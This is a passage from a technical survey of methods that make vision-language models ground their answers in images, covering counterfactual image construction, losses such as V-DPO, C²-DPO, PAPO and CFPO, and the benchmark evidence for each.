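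$$-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}-\log\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}}$$

The second part is the same as S-VCO's reject term. The first part replaces the attend term and requires the right photo to score higher than both alternatives at once. $Z$ cancels in the DPO comparisons but not in the rankings. By the same convexity argument as before, symmetry still limits how much an image-blind reward can lower the two rankings' combined loss, which falls only from 3.58 to 3.53.

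Kim and Yoon trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 5,000 pairs of similar photos. The share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 55.7% to 12.3%, while DPO on the same dataset lowered it to 28.3%. AMBER coverage rose from 51.6% to 58.9%, so the model wasn't just mentioning fewer objects. With Qwen2-VL-7B, however, coverage fell from 72.1% to 62.0% as the AMBER hallucination rate fell from 54.5% to 23.5%. There is no DPO run on that model for comparison.

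The ablations, again on LLaVA-1.5-7B, suggest that ranking helps more on AMBER and symmetry helps more on MMHalBench. The AMBER hallucination rate was 20.8% for the full method, 21.3% without symmetry and 24.0% without ranking. On MMHalBench, the corresponding rates were 43%, 49% and 47%. Removing both the ranking and the no-image input gave 23.7% on AMBER and 49% on MMHalBench, no clear change from removing the ranking alone. The no-image midpoint that JoMPO shares with S-VCO may therefore contribute little.

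JoMPO also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA from 68.5% to 63.7%. Kim and Yoon point out that many of those questions don't need an image. That explains why the method wouldn't help there, but not why accuracy fell.

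## How are counterfactual images made, and what can go wrong with them?

Losses that compare two images reward a model for reacting to any difference between them. For the photo of lemons, the ideal second image has apples in the bowl and is otherwise the same photo. Such an image is hard to make, so most methods use one in which much more than the fruit has changed, or sometimes one in which the fruit hasn't changed at all.

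### Random images, crops and noise

The simplest counterfactual image is a random photo. For mDPO, Wang and colleagues compared random photos with crops of the original, again using Bunny and Object HalBench. With random photos as the rejected images, 40.7% of descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 40.3% without any image comparison, so random photos did not reduce hallucination on this test. Larger crops lowered the rate to 33.7% and small ones to 27.0%.

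A random photo is probably too easy to reject. If it shows a bus, the model can lower the loss by making "lemons" less likely for pictures of traffic, which doesn't help it tell lemons from apples.

Wang and colleagues give the size of the small crop as 0–20%, but it is unclear whether this is the share of the photo kept or removed. If they keep at most a fifth, the crop will often miss the lemons, and larger crops do worse because they include them more often. If they remove at most a fifth, the lemons are still in nearly every rejected image, and the loss mostly trains the model to give a correct answer lower probability. The first reading is more likely because it better explains the results and because standard random-crop software takes the share to keep as its setting.

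Even then, some crops still show the lemons. Suppose half of them do, and training makes the model more sensitive to the fruit and to nothing else. The probability of "lemons" then changes equally for the photo and for these crops, so their margin stays at zero and their loss at 0.693. Because these crops make up half the data, the average loss can't fall below 0.347. A model that learns to recognise crops can bring the average close to zero, so training on these data favours recognising crops over recognising lemons.

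CHiP's noisy copies have the same problem if the lemons are still recognisable.

### Choosing another real photo

An undamaged photo avoids this cue. For SymMPO, Liu and colleagues pair each photo with the most similar other photo in the dataset, as measured by CLIP. For the lemons, this might be a bowl of oranges on another kitchen table, so the two photos no longer differ in general subject. But the tablecloth, lighting and camera angle will differ along with the fruit, and the similar photo may show lemons too.

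Wu and colleagues built MVC, the dataset of minimally different images for S-VCO, by filtering existing counterfactual pairs with two image encoders. They kept pairs that are similar according to SigLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, but different according to DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The kind of encoder that many vision-language models use represents the two images in such a pair almost identically, but they still have a real visual difference. The filter doesn't check whether the response mentions that difference, and a change of background could also make two images differ in DINOv2. For spatial relations, they also flipped images horizontally. A flip makes "the bowl is left of the cup" false without any generation software, but it mirrors any text in the picture and is useful for little besides spatial relations.

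*Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MISP-DPO, which uses three rejected photos per example. The training examples come from RLHF-V and the rejected photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. For the original photo and each candidate, MISP-DPO combines CLIP's vectors for the photo and the question into one long vector, then subtracts the candidate's vector from the original's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units, breaks this difference into 128 factors, which ideally correspond to features such as object, colour and layout.

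A candidate scores highly if the autoencoder rebuilds its difference poorly and if the difference activates the units strongly. The method picks three photos one at a time, with a bonus for factors unlike those of the photos already picked. With $u_i$ for the image-contrast margin between the original and the $i$-th rejected photo, the loss is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-u_1}+e^{-u_2}+e^{-u_3}\right)$$

With a single rejected photo, this is mDPO's image-contrast loss.

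The selection favours photos that differ greatly from the original, and in several ways, which is nearly the opposite of changing one fact. It also never checks the response against the selected photos. In one of the paper's examples, the original shows a fruit cake, and some rejected photos still contain a cake, though not as the main subject.

The table compares the choices of rejected photo on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The HallusionBench columns give the share of questions the model answers correctly for every version of the image.

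| Rejected photos | MMHalBench hallucination rate, 7B | HallusionBench, 7B | MMHalBench hallucination rate, 3B | HallusionBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 11.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% | 37.1% |
| Three random | 16.7% | 44.0% | 16.7% | 37.4% |
| Three most similar | 12.5% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 36.9% |
| Three chosen with the autoencoder | 11.5% | 45.6% | 13.5% | 38.0% |

The autoencoder's choices did best or tied for best in every column, but the differences are small. On MMHalBench, the smaller model gave five fewer hallucinated answers than with plain DPO, and the larger model gave no fewer. The larger model scored 45.6% on HallusionBench, barely above its 45.3% before preference training. Random photos again added little or nothing, and the most similar photos were no better overall.

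Li and colleagues also report large gains over mDPO. That comparison is less useful because they trained mDPO with $\beta=0.1$ and their own method with $\beta=0.5$, and their method did worse at 0.1 than at 0.5.

### Generating a new scene or editing the photo

An image generator can produce "a bowl of apples on a wooden table" on request. Deng and colleagues object that no description lists everything in the original photo, so the generator fills in the rest with a new scene. They put this in causal terms. An image depends on the concept in question $c$ (here the fruit), the other contents of the scene $C$, and conditions $U$ such as style and lighting. A counterfactual image comes from an intervention that changes $c$ and holds the rest fixed:

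$$m=f(c,C,U),\qquad m'=f(c',C,U)$$

Retrieval and generation change $C$ and $U$ as well, and a model may find it easier to react to those than to the fruit.

Their editing pipeline approximates the intervention in four steps:

1. QwenVL-Plus, a vision-language model, reads the photo, the question and both responses, and plans an edit. If the rejected response contains a specific false detail, such as "apples", the edit makes it true. Otherwise the edit contradicts a detail in the chosen response.
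2. The same model rewrites the chosen response to fit the planned edit, changing as few words as possible. The original rejected response may contain other errors, so it can't serve as the right answer for the new photo.
3. Qwen-Image-Edit, an image-editing model, carries out the edit. The software pads the photo to a square first and removes the padding afterwards, which keeps the unedited parts aligned with the original.
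4. QwenVL-Plus compares the result with the plan and the new response. It corrects small errors in the text, and the pipeline discards failed edits.

About 21,400 examples yielded 19,453 edited ones. Of these, 10,632 change an attribute such as colour, 7,993 change whether an object is present, and only 828 change a relation between objects. The edited photos have a mean CLIP similarity of 94.72 to their originals, compared with 72.88 for generated images. So editing preserves most of the scene, but a high score doesn't show that the edit made the intended change, since an unchanged photo would score 100.

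Deng and colleagues tested six methods on two base models. Replacing generated images with edited ones raised the overall score in every case, by 0.08 to 1.23 points. Some of this gain may not come from the images, because the edited data also allowed every method to focus on the words that describe the edit. For IC-VCO on LLaVA-Next-Interleave, editing added 0.52 points, but about half of that gain disappeared when the method was not restricted to those words.

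The shortage of relation edits also seems to matter. On the same base model, training with edited photos raised every method's AMBER accuracy on whether objects are present by 2 to 6 points, but lowered every method's accuracy on relations by up to 5 points. Results for relations were mixed on the other base model.

### Removing an object that the model expects

Yang and colleagues' method, HII-DPO, builds images that provoke hallucinations. It uses an object detector to find an object, such as the sink in a photo of a kitchen. It then masks the sink and reruns the detector, repeating both steps until the detector no longer finds a sink. The model being trained describes the masked photo ten times, and the photo stays in the dataset only if at least five descriptions still mention a sink.

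The model also writes the preference pairs. Both responses in a pair start with the same text and then differ in one sentence. The chosen sentence mentions only objects that the detector finds in the masked photo, and the rejected sentence mentions at least one object that it doesn't find. The loss is ordinary DPO, conditioned on the masked photo.

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%. When the software masked each object only once, the share was 9.2%. Yang and colleagues explain that a single mask can leave parts of the object visible, so the detector may still find it and the labels become ambiguous.

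As with AVES-DPO's pairs, a model can lower the loss partly by mentioning typical objects less often. Chosen sentences for other photos can mention a sink when one is visible, but the dataset doesn't systematically pair each masked photo with its original.

The benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from similar images can't detect this. It contains about 800 masked photos, and the model is asked whether the missing object is visible. HII-DPO lowered the rate of wrong "yes" answers from 52.2% to 28.1%, but a model that always answered "no" would score a perfect 0%. The AMBER results don't include coverage, so they don't settle the question either. General ability held up fairly well. Accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary questions about photos, fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%.

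Yang and colleagues also added an image comparison to SENTINEL's training data, with the masked photos as the rejected images. Compared with SENTINEL alone, the hallucination rate fell from 5.5% to 1.5% on Object HalBench and from 14.6% to 6.7% on AMBER. Scores on all four general benchmarks also fell, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

They attribute the problem to statements that remain true after masking. Suppose the chosen description is "a kitchen with a sink, a window and a wooden table". Masking the sink leaves the window and the table visible, but the image comparison lowers the probability of the whole description. A more local edit leaves more of a long description true, which makes the problem worse. Comparing two responses under the edited photo avoids much of it, because the text before the first difference cancels.

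### Changing the data behind a chart

A chart comes from code, so one can change a single fact almost exactly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, do this with ChartCF. They give GPT-5 a chart, its plotting code, a question and the answer, and ask it to change only the elements that determine the answer. For "Which bar is higher?", it might lower bar A so that the answer becomes B. Running the new code draws the second chart with the same colours, labels and random seed. (Plotting software may still rescale an axis when a value changes.)

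Of 10,512 charts, 10,428 yielded a valid pair, at a cost of about $427. Annotators accepted 98 of the 100 pairs they inspected. That is good quality, although with a sample of this size, the true error rate could be as high as about 7%.

Training used the roughly 4,000 pairs with the least similar charts. On CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 61.4% to 68.9%. Supervised tuning on 300,000 samples from ECD, the dataset that supplied the original charts, reached 67.4%. But supervised tuning on just the 4,000 corresponding samples reached 65.9%, so most of ECD's gain didn't require the full dataset. Adding the 4,000 counterfactual charts as further supervised samples gave 65.1%. The comparisons between charts and answers therefore added about three or four points here.

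Bao and colleagues also trained the model on the same pairs with several losses.

| Loss | CharXiv accuracy | ChartQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChartCF (DPO plus image comparison) | 68.9% | 87.0% |
| mDPO (adds the anchor) | 68.1% | 87.3% |
| S-VCO | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| S-VCO without the flipped copy | 68.4% | 86.0% |

All four beat ECD on both tests, and they differ by at most 1.3 points. The choice of model to edit the code made a larger difference. With 2,000 pairs each, CharXiv accuracy ranged from 66.2% when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the edits to 69.5% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. When the counterfactuals are good, the exact form of the loss may therefore matter less than the data.

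In another experiment, Bao and colleagues tested whether irrelevant changes do harm. They made a second set of 10,000 pairs in which GPT-5 also altered things like colours and unrelated data points. CharXiv accuracy was 64.6% with these pairs and 67.1% with the original ones, which supports changing one fact at a time.

However, the smallest changes did not work best. When Bao and colleagues split the original pairs by similarity, the less similar half gave 69.3% and the more similar half only 61.8%, hardly better than no training. Nearly all of the difference was in descriptive questions, such as reading a label or an axis. This may be because the vision encoder was frozen. If it produces almost the same vectors for both charts, the language model can't learn to tell them apart and learns only to prefer one answer. The two halves may also contain different kinds of questions.

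A useful edit probably has to leave the rest of the image unchanged and still be visible to the model's encoder. Turning lemons into apples does both, which may be why edited photos have an advantage over generated ones even though they are more similar to the originals. A slightly different axis label may be too hard to see.

### Traces of editing and wrong labels

Both charts in a ChartCF pair come from the same plotting software, so neither looks edited. A model that edits photos may leave traces, such as unusually smooth textures. Deng and colleagues themselves warn of artefacts, and even with a symmetric loss, a model can combine such traces with cues in the text. Their data may make this easier, because in 81% of the examples the edit makes a false detail from the rejected response true. The edited photo may therefore often be the one whose content is more likely under the language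 prior.

One could test for such traces by training a classifier to tell edited photos from originals. Running the original through the same editor, but changing only something irrelevant, might help by leaving similar traces in both photos. Deng and colleagues don't report doing either.

An edit can also change more than the planned fact. Turning lemons into apples changes the colour of the fruit and perhaps the number of pieces. This doesn't affect the question "What fruit is in the bowl?", but it makes a long description wrong if it still mentions "five yellow fruits". The verification step should catch some of these cases, but it uses QwenVL-Plus, the same model that planned the edit, so a detail the model misreads may pass both times. HII-DPO has a similar weakness, because it uses one detector to decide both when an object is gone and which sentences are false. If the detector misses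 a half-hidden sink, a true sentence about the sink becomes the rejected one.

Such errors are hard to detect from the training results. During training, IC-VCO ranked the responses correctly less often with edited photos than with generated ones. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that the edited pairs are harder, but failed edits and wrong labels would have the same effect. A human check of a random sample, like the one for ChartCF, would help separate the two explanations.

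## Can the loss reward the effect of the image directly?

A good counterfactual photo takes effort to make, and symmetric methods also need a correct answer for it. A cheaper approach is to remove or damage the original photo, see how much the model's probabilities change, and make that change part of the training objective. For a response $y$, the effect of the image is

$$G(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q)}$$

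where the denominator is the response's probability without the image. If the photo raises "lemons" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers "apples" from 0.8 to 0.4, the two effects are 1.10 and −0.69. The photo then adds $\Delta G=1.79$ to the log-odds of "lemons" over "apples".

### V-DPO

Xie and colleagues built this effect into DPO in 2024. They borrowed from classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow a prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference between their predictions with and without it. V-DPO adds a bonus to the objective that RLHF maximises:

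$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid m,q)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q)\big)$$

The new KL term is the average of $G$ over the policy's own responses. If we hold the no-image probabilities fixed and $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}-\alpha\,G(y)+C(m,q)$$

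The constant $C$ is the same for every response to one input, so it cancels when we compare two responses. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(M_V)$, with

$$M_V=M-\alpha\,\Delta G$$

The bonus is subtracted because it already accounts for part of the policy's preference for "lemons", so only the rest counts as learned reward. To account for the same human choice, the policy needs a stronger preference than under plain DPO, which is how the subtraction is supposed to strengthen the image's effect.

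During training, Xie and colleagues treat $G$ as a constant, so the optimiser can't lower the loss by changing the no-image probabilities. A V-DPO step on one pair therefore points in the same direction as a DPO step and differs only in size. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha=0.025$, $\Delta G$ starts at 0, and training has raised the log-odds of "lemons" by 10. If they rose equally without the photo, $M_V$ rises by 1 and the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If they rose only with the photo, $M_V$ rises by 0.75 and the weight falls to 0.32. V-DPO thus rewards the image's effect rather indirectly, by training a little longer on pairs where the preference comes from the photo.

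For the human corrections in RLHF-V, Xie and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$. The derivation fails with this setting, because the entropy terms cancel and the best policy puts all its probability on one response. One can still compute the loss, but a preference that grows only when the model is given the photo no longer reduces the pair's weight at all. Some of V-DPO's advantage on these data could therefore come from training harder on each pair, as DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would.

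They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B with both losses, on the human corrections and on 5,000 synthetic pairs, some of which contrast responses and some images.

| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | MMHalBench hallucination rate | POPE F1 | HallusionBench, every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 62% | 86.0 | 13.2% |
| DPO, synthetic pairs | 33.6% | 59% | 86.4 | 22.0% |
| V-DPO, synthetic pairs | 30.8% | 53% | 86.9 | 22.2% |
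| DPO, human corrections | 27.3% | 60% | 87.1 | 16.7% |
| V-DPO, human corrections | 27.3% | 56% | 87.2 | 17.4% |

V-DPO never did worse than DPO here, but apart from the synthetic AMBER result the differences are small. On MMHalBench they are about six and four answers. The large gain on HallusionBench comes almost entirely from the synthetic data, since plain DPO gets it too. On the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B, V-DPO had a lower AMBER rate than DPO with human corrections (42.3% versus 46.3%), but only a slightly lower one with synthetic pairs (46.6% versus 47.5%).

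Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ on the synthetic data moved the model far from its starting point and made hallucination worse. The no-image probabilities also drift during training, because they come from the weights being trained. When Xie and colleagues computed these probabilities with the original model instead, the share of hallucinated object mentions on AMBER fell from 6.6% to 6.3% with synthetic pairs and from 5.6% to 5.2% with human corrections.

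### Contextual preference gain

Ko and colleagues train the difference itself. Let $x$ be the full input and $x'$ a copy with something removed or damaged. Contextual preference gain (CPG) is the margin with the full context minus the margin with the degraded one:

$$\mathrm{CPG}(x,x')=M(x)-M(x')$$

$Z$ cancels within each margin, as in ordinary DPO, so the gain compares two contexts without the leftover term in mDPO's image comparison. If $x'$ is the input without its image, the gain is the image part of the margin, which equals $\beta$ times the increase in $\Delta G$ from the reference model to the policy.

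If the reward ignores the image, both margins equal $r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l)$, so the gain is zero. For example, the earlier reward multiplies the odds of "apples" by 4 whatever the photo shows. At $\beta=1$, the margin for "lemons" is −1.386 under both images. The gain stays at zero, whereas the same change lowered the loss in mDPO's image comparison.

This guarantee requires $x'$ to lack the image. If $x'$ lacks a caption instead, a model can get a large gain by reading the caption and ignoring the image.

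The method, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2\text{-}DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(M(x)\big)-\lambda_c\log\sigma\big(M(x)-M(x')\big)-\lambda_u\log\sigma\big(M(x')\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the full input. The second, the calibration term, rewards the gain. The third applies DPO to the degraded input, because otherwise the model could increase the gain by learning to prefer the wrong response whenever context is missing.

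How well this works depends on the weights. For LLaVA, $\lambda_c$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_u$ is 0.5, so the loss pushes $M(x')$ up from the start. For Qwen2-VL-2B, $\lambda_c$ is 0.5 and $\lambda_u$ is 0.3, so the loss at first pushes $M(x')$ down. But as long as $M(x)$ is not negative, the loss-minimising value of $M(x')$ is never below $\log 0.6\approx-0.51$, so the third term limits how far the loss pushes it down.

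If $x'$ lacks the image, the third term trains the model to prefer "lemons" without seeing the bowl, which is the kind of preference the method should avoid. With balanced data this effect would cancel out, since other pairs would prefer "apples" for the same question.

### What the C²-DPO experiments changed

In their main experiments, Ko and colleagues use SENTINEL's training pairs. The prompts in these pairs also contain an accurate description of part of the image, and $x'$ is the same prompt without that description. Both inputs include the image, so the results are only indirect evidence about how the model uses it.

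The near-zero gains mentioned earlier came from experiments with 2,000 training examples and Qwen2-VL-2B, trained with DPO, SimPO (which replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token) or RDPO (the length-corrected loss that Park and colleagues tested). The gain rose steadily during training with C²-DPO.

Across several models, a higher gain correlated with less hallucination, but the models may differ in other ways that affect both. The ablation is a better test because it changes the loss while keeping the model and data the same. The table gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, and the hallucination rate on AMBER.

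| Loss | Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER, LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER, Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the description in the prompt | 5.9% | 2.5% | 14.9% | 17.5% |
| Plus the calibration term | 5.9% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| Plus DPO without the description | 7.1% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 22.5% |
| All three terms | 4.8% | 1.6% | 13.8% | 16.1% |

The calibration term, which rewards the gain, brought no improvement when used alone. This counts against the idea that a higher gain by itself reduces hallucination, although Ko and colleagues don't report the gain for that run. Any increase in the gain may have come from a lower $M(x')$, which the third term is meant to prevent.

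The full loss scored best in every column, but only by small margins. If the test has 300 descriptions, as in the version that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used, each improvement on Object HalBench amounts to about three descriptions. Ko and colleagues also chose $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ using scores on the same benchmark. Other weights gave LLaVA rates from 5.5% to 7.4%, compared with 5.9% without the extra terms, so some did worse than leaving the terms out. Most of the reduction from the untrained models' 52.7% and 16.1% came from DPO and the description in the prompt. The reported AMBER scores leave out coverage, so the models may also be describing less of each image.

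The most relevant runs are in the supplement, where Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with the same loss but degraded the image instead and kept the description.

| What $x'$ changes | Object HalBench | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra terms | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Noise added to the image | 1.7% | 18.1% |
| Image removed | 1.6% | 18.2% |
| Description from another example | 1.6% | 17.1% |
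| Description removed | 1.6% | 16.1% |

Rewarding the effect of the image improved results on Object HalBench as much as rewarding the effect of the description, but made results on AMBER slightly worse. Ko and colleagues suggest that degrading the image removes the main evidence and so weakens the contrast. The third term may also contribute, because in these runs it rewards choosing the right response with little or no help from the image. The description also reveals part of what the image shows, so the gain measures only what the image adds to the description.

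Part of the benefit may have nothing to do with images. All four degradations gave nearly the same result on Object HalBench. If the gain taught the model to use a particular input, one would expect the choice of input to matter more. The loss also helped a text-only model when the whole prompt was removed in $x'$, raising its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 27.4% to 29.7%.

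### PAPO: a bonus in online reinforcement learning

The same idea works without preference pairs. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of online reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of five answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.22 and each wrong answer about −0.82.

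A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read the diagram or guessed. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, hides part of the image, typically 60% of its patches, and rewards the model when this changes its predictions. With $m_{\mathrm{mask}}$ for the masked image, the objective to maximise is

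$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid m_{\mathrm{mask}},q)\big)-\eta_1H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2H[\pi_\theta^{\mathrm{mask}}]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions with the intact and the masked image. The KL term has no upper limit, and Wang, Guo and colleagues warn that a model can exploit it until its performance collapses. They noticed that both entropies rise when this happens, so the last two terms penalise high entropy. Hiding random patches worked better than hiding the most prominent ones.

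| Base model and algorithm | Average accuracy without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The gain was largest with DAPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, mostly because the baseline run collapsed late in training and ended below GRPO.

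Wang, Guo and colleagues report larger gains on tasks where the question gives few clues about the image, as one would hope. For the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the average score rose by 5.3 points on these tasks and by 1.0 on the others. But most of the 5.3-point gain came from a single counting test, where the score rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Scores on the other three image-dependent tests rose by 1.7 points on average. A manual count found 30.5% fewer perception errors after PAPO.

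### CFPO: hiding what the model attends to

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, object that random masking often misses the details that matter. They intervene inside the network. In an attention layer, each question token has a score for how much it draws on each image token. CFPO marks the scores that are more than two standard deviations above the mean. Where a score is marked, the question token receives the average content of all image tokens instead of the content of that one. With $A$ for the attention scores, $V$ for the tokens' content, $\bar V$ for the average and $S$ for the marks (1 or 0), the layer's output becomes

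$$Z_{\mathrm{cf}}=\big(A\odot(1-S)\big)V+(A\odot S)\bar V$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (This $Z$ is not a partition function.) The altered layers give a second set of predictions, $\pi_{\mathrm{cf}}$, and CFPO adds $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{cf}})$ to the objective, sometimes with an entropy term. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | Average over ten benchmarks | POPE |
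|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.9% | 87.1% |
| GRPO with PAPO | 54.6% | 86.5% |
| GRPO with CFPO | 55.3% | 87.9% |
| DAPO | 55.6% | 88.4% |
| DAPO with PAPO | 57.2% | 86.4% |
| DAPO with CFPO | 58.5% | 88.5% |

CFPO had the best average with both algorithms. PAPO also raised the average, but it lowered accuracy on POPE, which tests only whether a model can tell if an object is in the photo. So a model can become more sensitive to missing patches and better at diagram problems while getting slightly worse at reporting what is in a photo.

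With DAPO, much of CFPO's lead over PAPO depends on the entropy term. Without it, CFPO averaged 57.4%, almost the same as PAPO. Yu, Sun and colleagues don't report results for DAPO with only the entropy term added, which would show how much of the improvement comes from the image.

Doubling $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.02 in DAPO, again without the entropy term, made training unstable, and the average fell to 56.4%. Training with GRPO stayed stable at 0.02 and 0.03, probably because GRPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. CFPO also makes each training step about 50% slower.

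The type of damage also matters. When Yu, Sun and colleagues replaced $\bar V$ with the average content of *text* tokens, GRPO with CFPO scored 53.9%, no better than GRPO alone, even though the model still received a bonus for reacting to the change.

### Earning the bonus without reading the image better

The simplest way for a model to exploit such a bonus is to get worse at answering without the image. Suppose it answers "lemons" with probability 0.8 for the intact photo and 0.2 for the masked one, and "apples" otherwise. The KL divergence is 0.83. If training lowers the probability for the masked photo to 0.02, the divergence rises to 2.63, although the model answers the intact photo as before. Lowering this probability is also wrong if the lemons remain visible between the hidden patches.

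PAPO's entropy terms don't prevent this. The entropy of the model's predictions for the masked photo falls from 0.50 before the change to 0.10 after it, so becoming confidently wrong also satisfies the penalty. The penalty does discourage the model from answering masked photos at random.

The formula that both papers print for estimating the KL term makes the problem worse. It is $\rho-\log\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the response's probability under the intact image to its probability under the altered one. For responses that the model samples with the intact image, the standard estimator uses $1/\rho$ in place of $\rho$. If the code follows the printed formula, the average bonus in the example rises about twentyfold, from 1.42 to 28.4, while the true divergence roughly triples. A bonus that grows this fast could help explain the collapses.

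One could cap the bonus by changing what the model has to differ from. If the comparison were the average of its predictions over many real photos, the average divergence would be the mutual information between photo and answer. With two possible answers, that is at most $\log 2\approx0.69$. The model could then approach the maximum only by giving different answers to different photos. (This follows from information theory and isn't in either paper.)

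A model can also react to the damage itself, as it can with mDPO's cropped images. C²-DPO resists this because a drop in log-probability cancels in the margin if it is equal for both responses. But the model could still learn to prefer the shorter response when the photo looks intact and to have no preference when it looks damaged. With a margin of 2 for the intact photo and 0 for the damaged one, the gain is 2 and the calibration term falls from 0.693 to 0.127. The third term counteracts this difference, but only by teaching the model the same preference for the damaged photo.

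Another weakness of PAPO and CFPO is that their bonus ignores whether the answer is right. A model that says "apples" for the photo of lemons and "lemons" for the masked copy gets the same bonus as one that does the reverse. Only the accuracy reward distinguishes the two. In GRPO, that reward has no effect when the answers to a question are all wrong or all right, because every advantage is then zero. The bonus still applies, so on the hardest questions the model may be trained to depend on the image without any signal about how to use it correctly. DAPO avoids this by skipping questions whose answers are all wrong or all right.

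V-DPO protects most directly against the model getting worse without the image, because no gradient passes through the no-image probabilities, and the version that takes them from the original model keeps them from drifting. PAPO and CFPO rely on small coefficients, GRPO's reference penalty, and entropy terms. It is unclear whether the entropy terms lower or raise entropy. Wang, Guo and colleagues say their terms keep it low, whereas Yu, Sun and colleagues say their term preserves exploration, which would require keeping it high. Both papers print the entropy as $\log\pi$, without the minus sign.

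None of the four methods penalises a response to an irrelevant change, so none trains the second half of causal use. CFPO comes closest to testing what the answer depends on, and Yu, Sun and colleagues describe it as a causal guarantee, but it tests only the regions that the model already attends to. If the model attends to a blue tablecloth and answers "lemons" because of it, hiding the tablecloth changes the prediction and earns the bonus. In one of their examples, the question is how many pieces of pizza would remain if someone ate half. The CFPO model correctly answers 2, but its reasoning includes the claim that the image shows all the slices taken out.

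## How can one tell whether the trained model uses the image?

To test whether the image causally affects the model's responses, one changes the image and compares the responses. The table lists four such tests for a photo of lemons on a blue tablecloth.

| Test | Example | Expected of a model that uses the image | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Ask about the fruit with a blank photo | It loses accuracy | A model that goes by the tablecloth |
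| Swap the image | Show a photo of a street | "Lemons" becomes less likely | A model that reacts to any difference in the scene |
| Change the relevant fact | Put apples in the same bowl | The answer becomes "apples" | A model that reacts to signs of editing |
| Change only irrelevant features | Replace the tablecloth | The answer stays "lemons" | A model that ignores the image |

Changing the fruit and changing the tablecloth together match the definition of causal use, and neither is enough alone.

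### Removing the image

An easy test is to rerun any benchmark without its images. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) did this with two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO and the other with DAPO. Without images, one version lost 3.7 points on average over six benchmarks, and the other gained 0.5. Their text-only averages of 58.3 and 56.3 were still far above the 43.0 of the model before this training, so most of the improvement remained without the images. In some examples, the DAPO model made up the values that the missing image should have supplied and still reached the right answer.

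These models were not trained with DPO. The closest result for DPO comes from Xie and colleagues, who replaced the visual input with zeros before and after training and found that part of the learned preference remained.

*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* tested 17 models on questions about metastases in lymph-node tissue, giving each model a blank image, the whole slide, or only the region that people had marked as the lesion. A model that uses the image should do better with the slide than with the blank image, and better still with the lesion. Most of the models gave the same predictions in all three conditions.

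The paper also proposes a score, evidence-weighted accuracy, that combines accuracy with the image and accuracy with a blank one:

$$\mathrm{EWA}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{image}}\times\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{image}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}\right)$$

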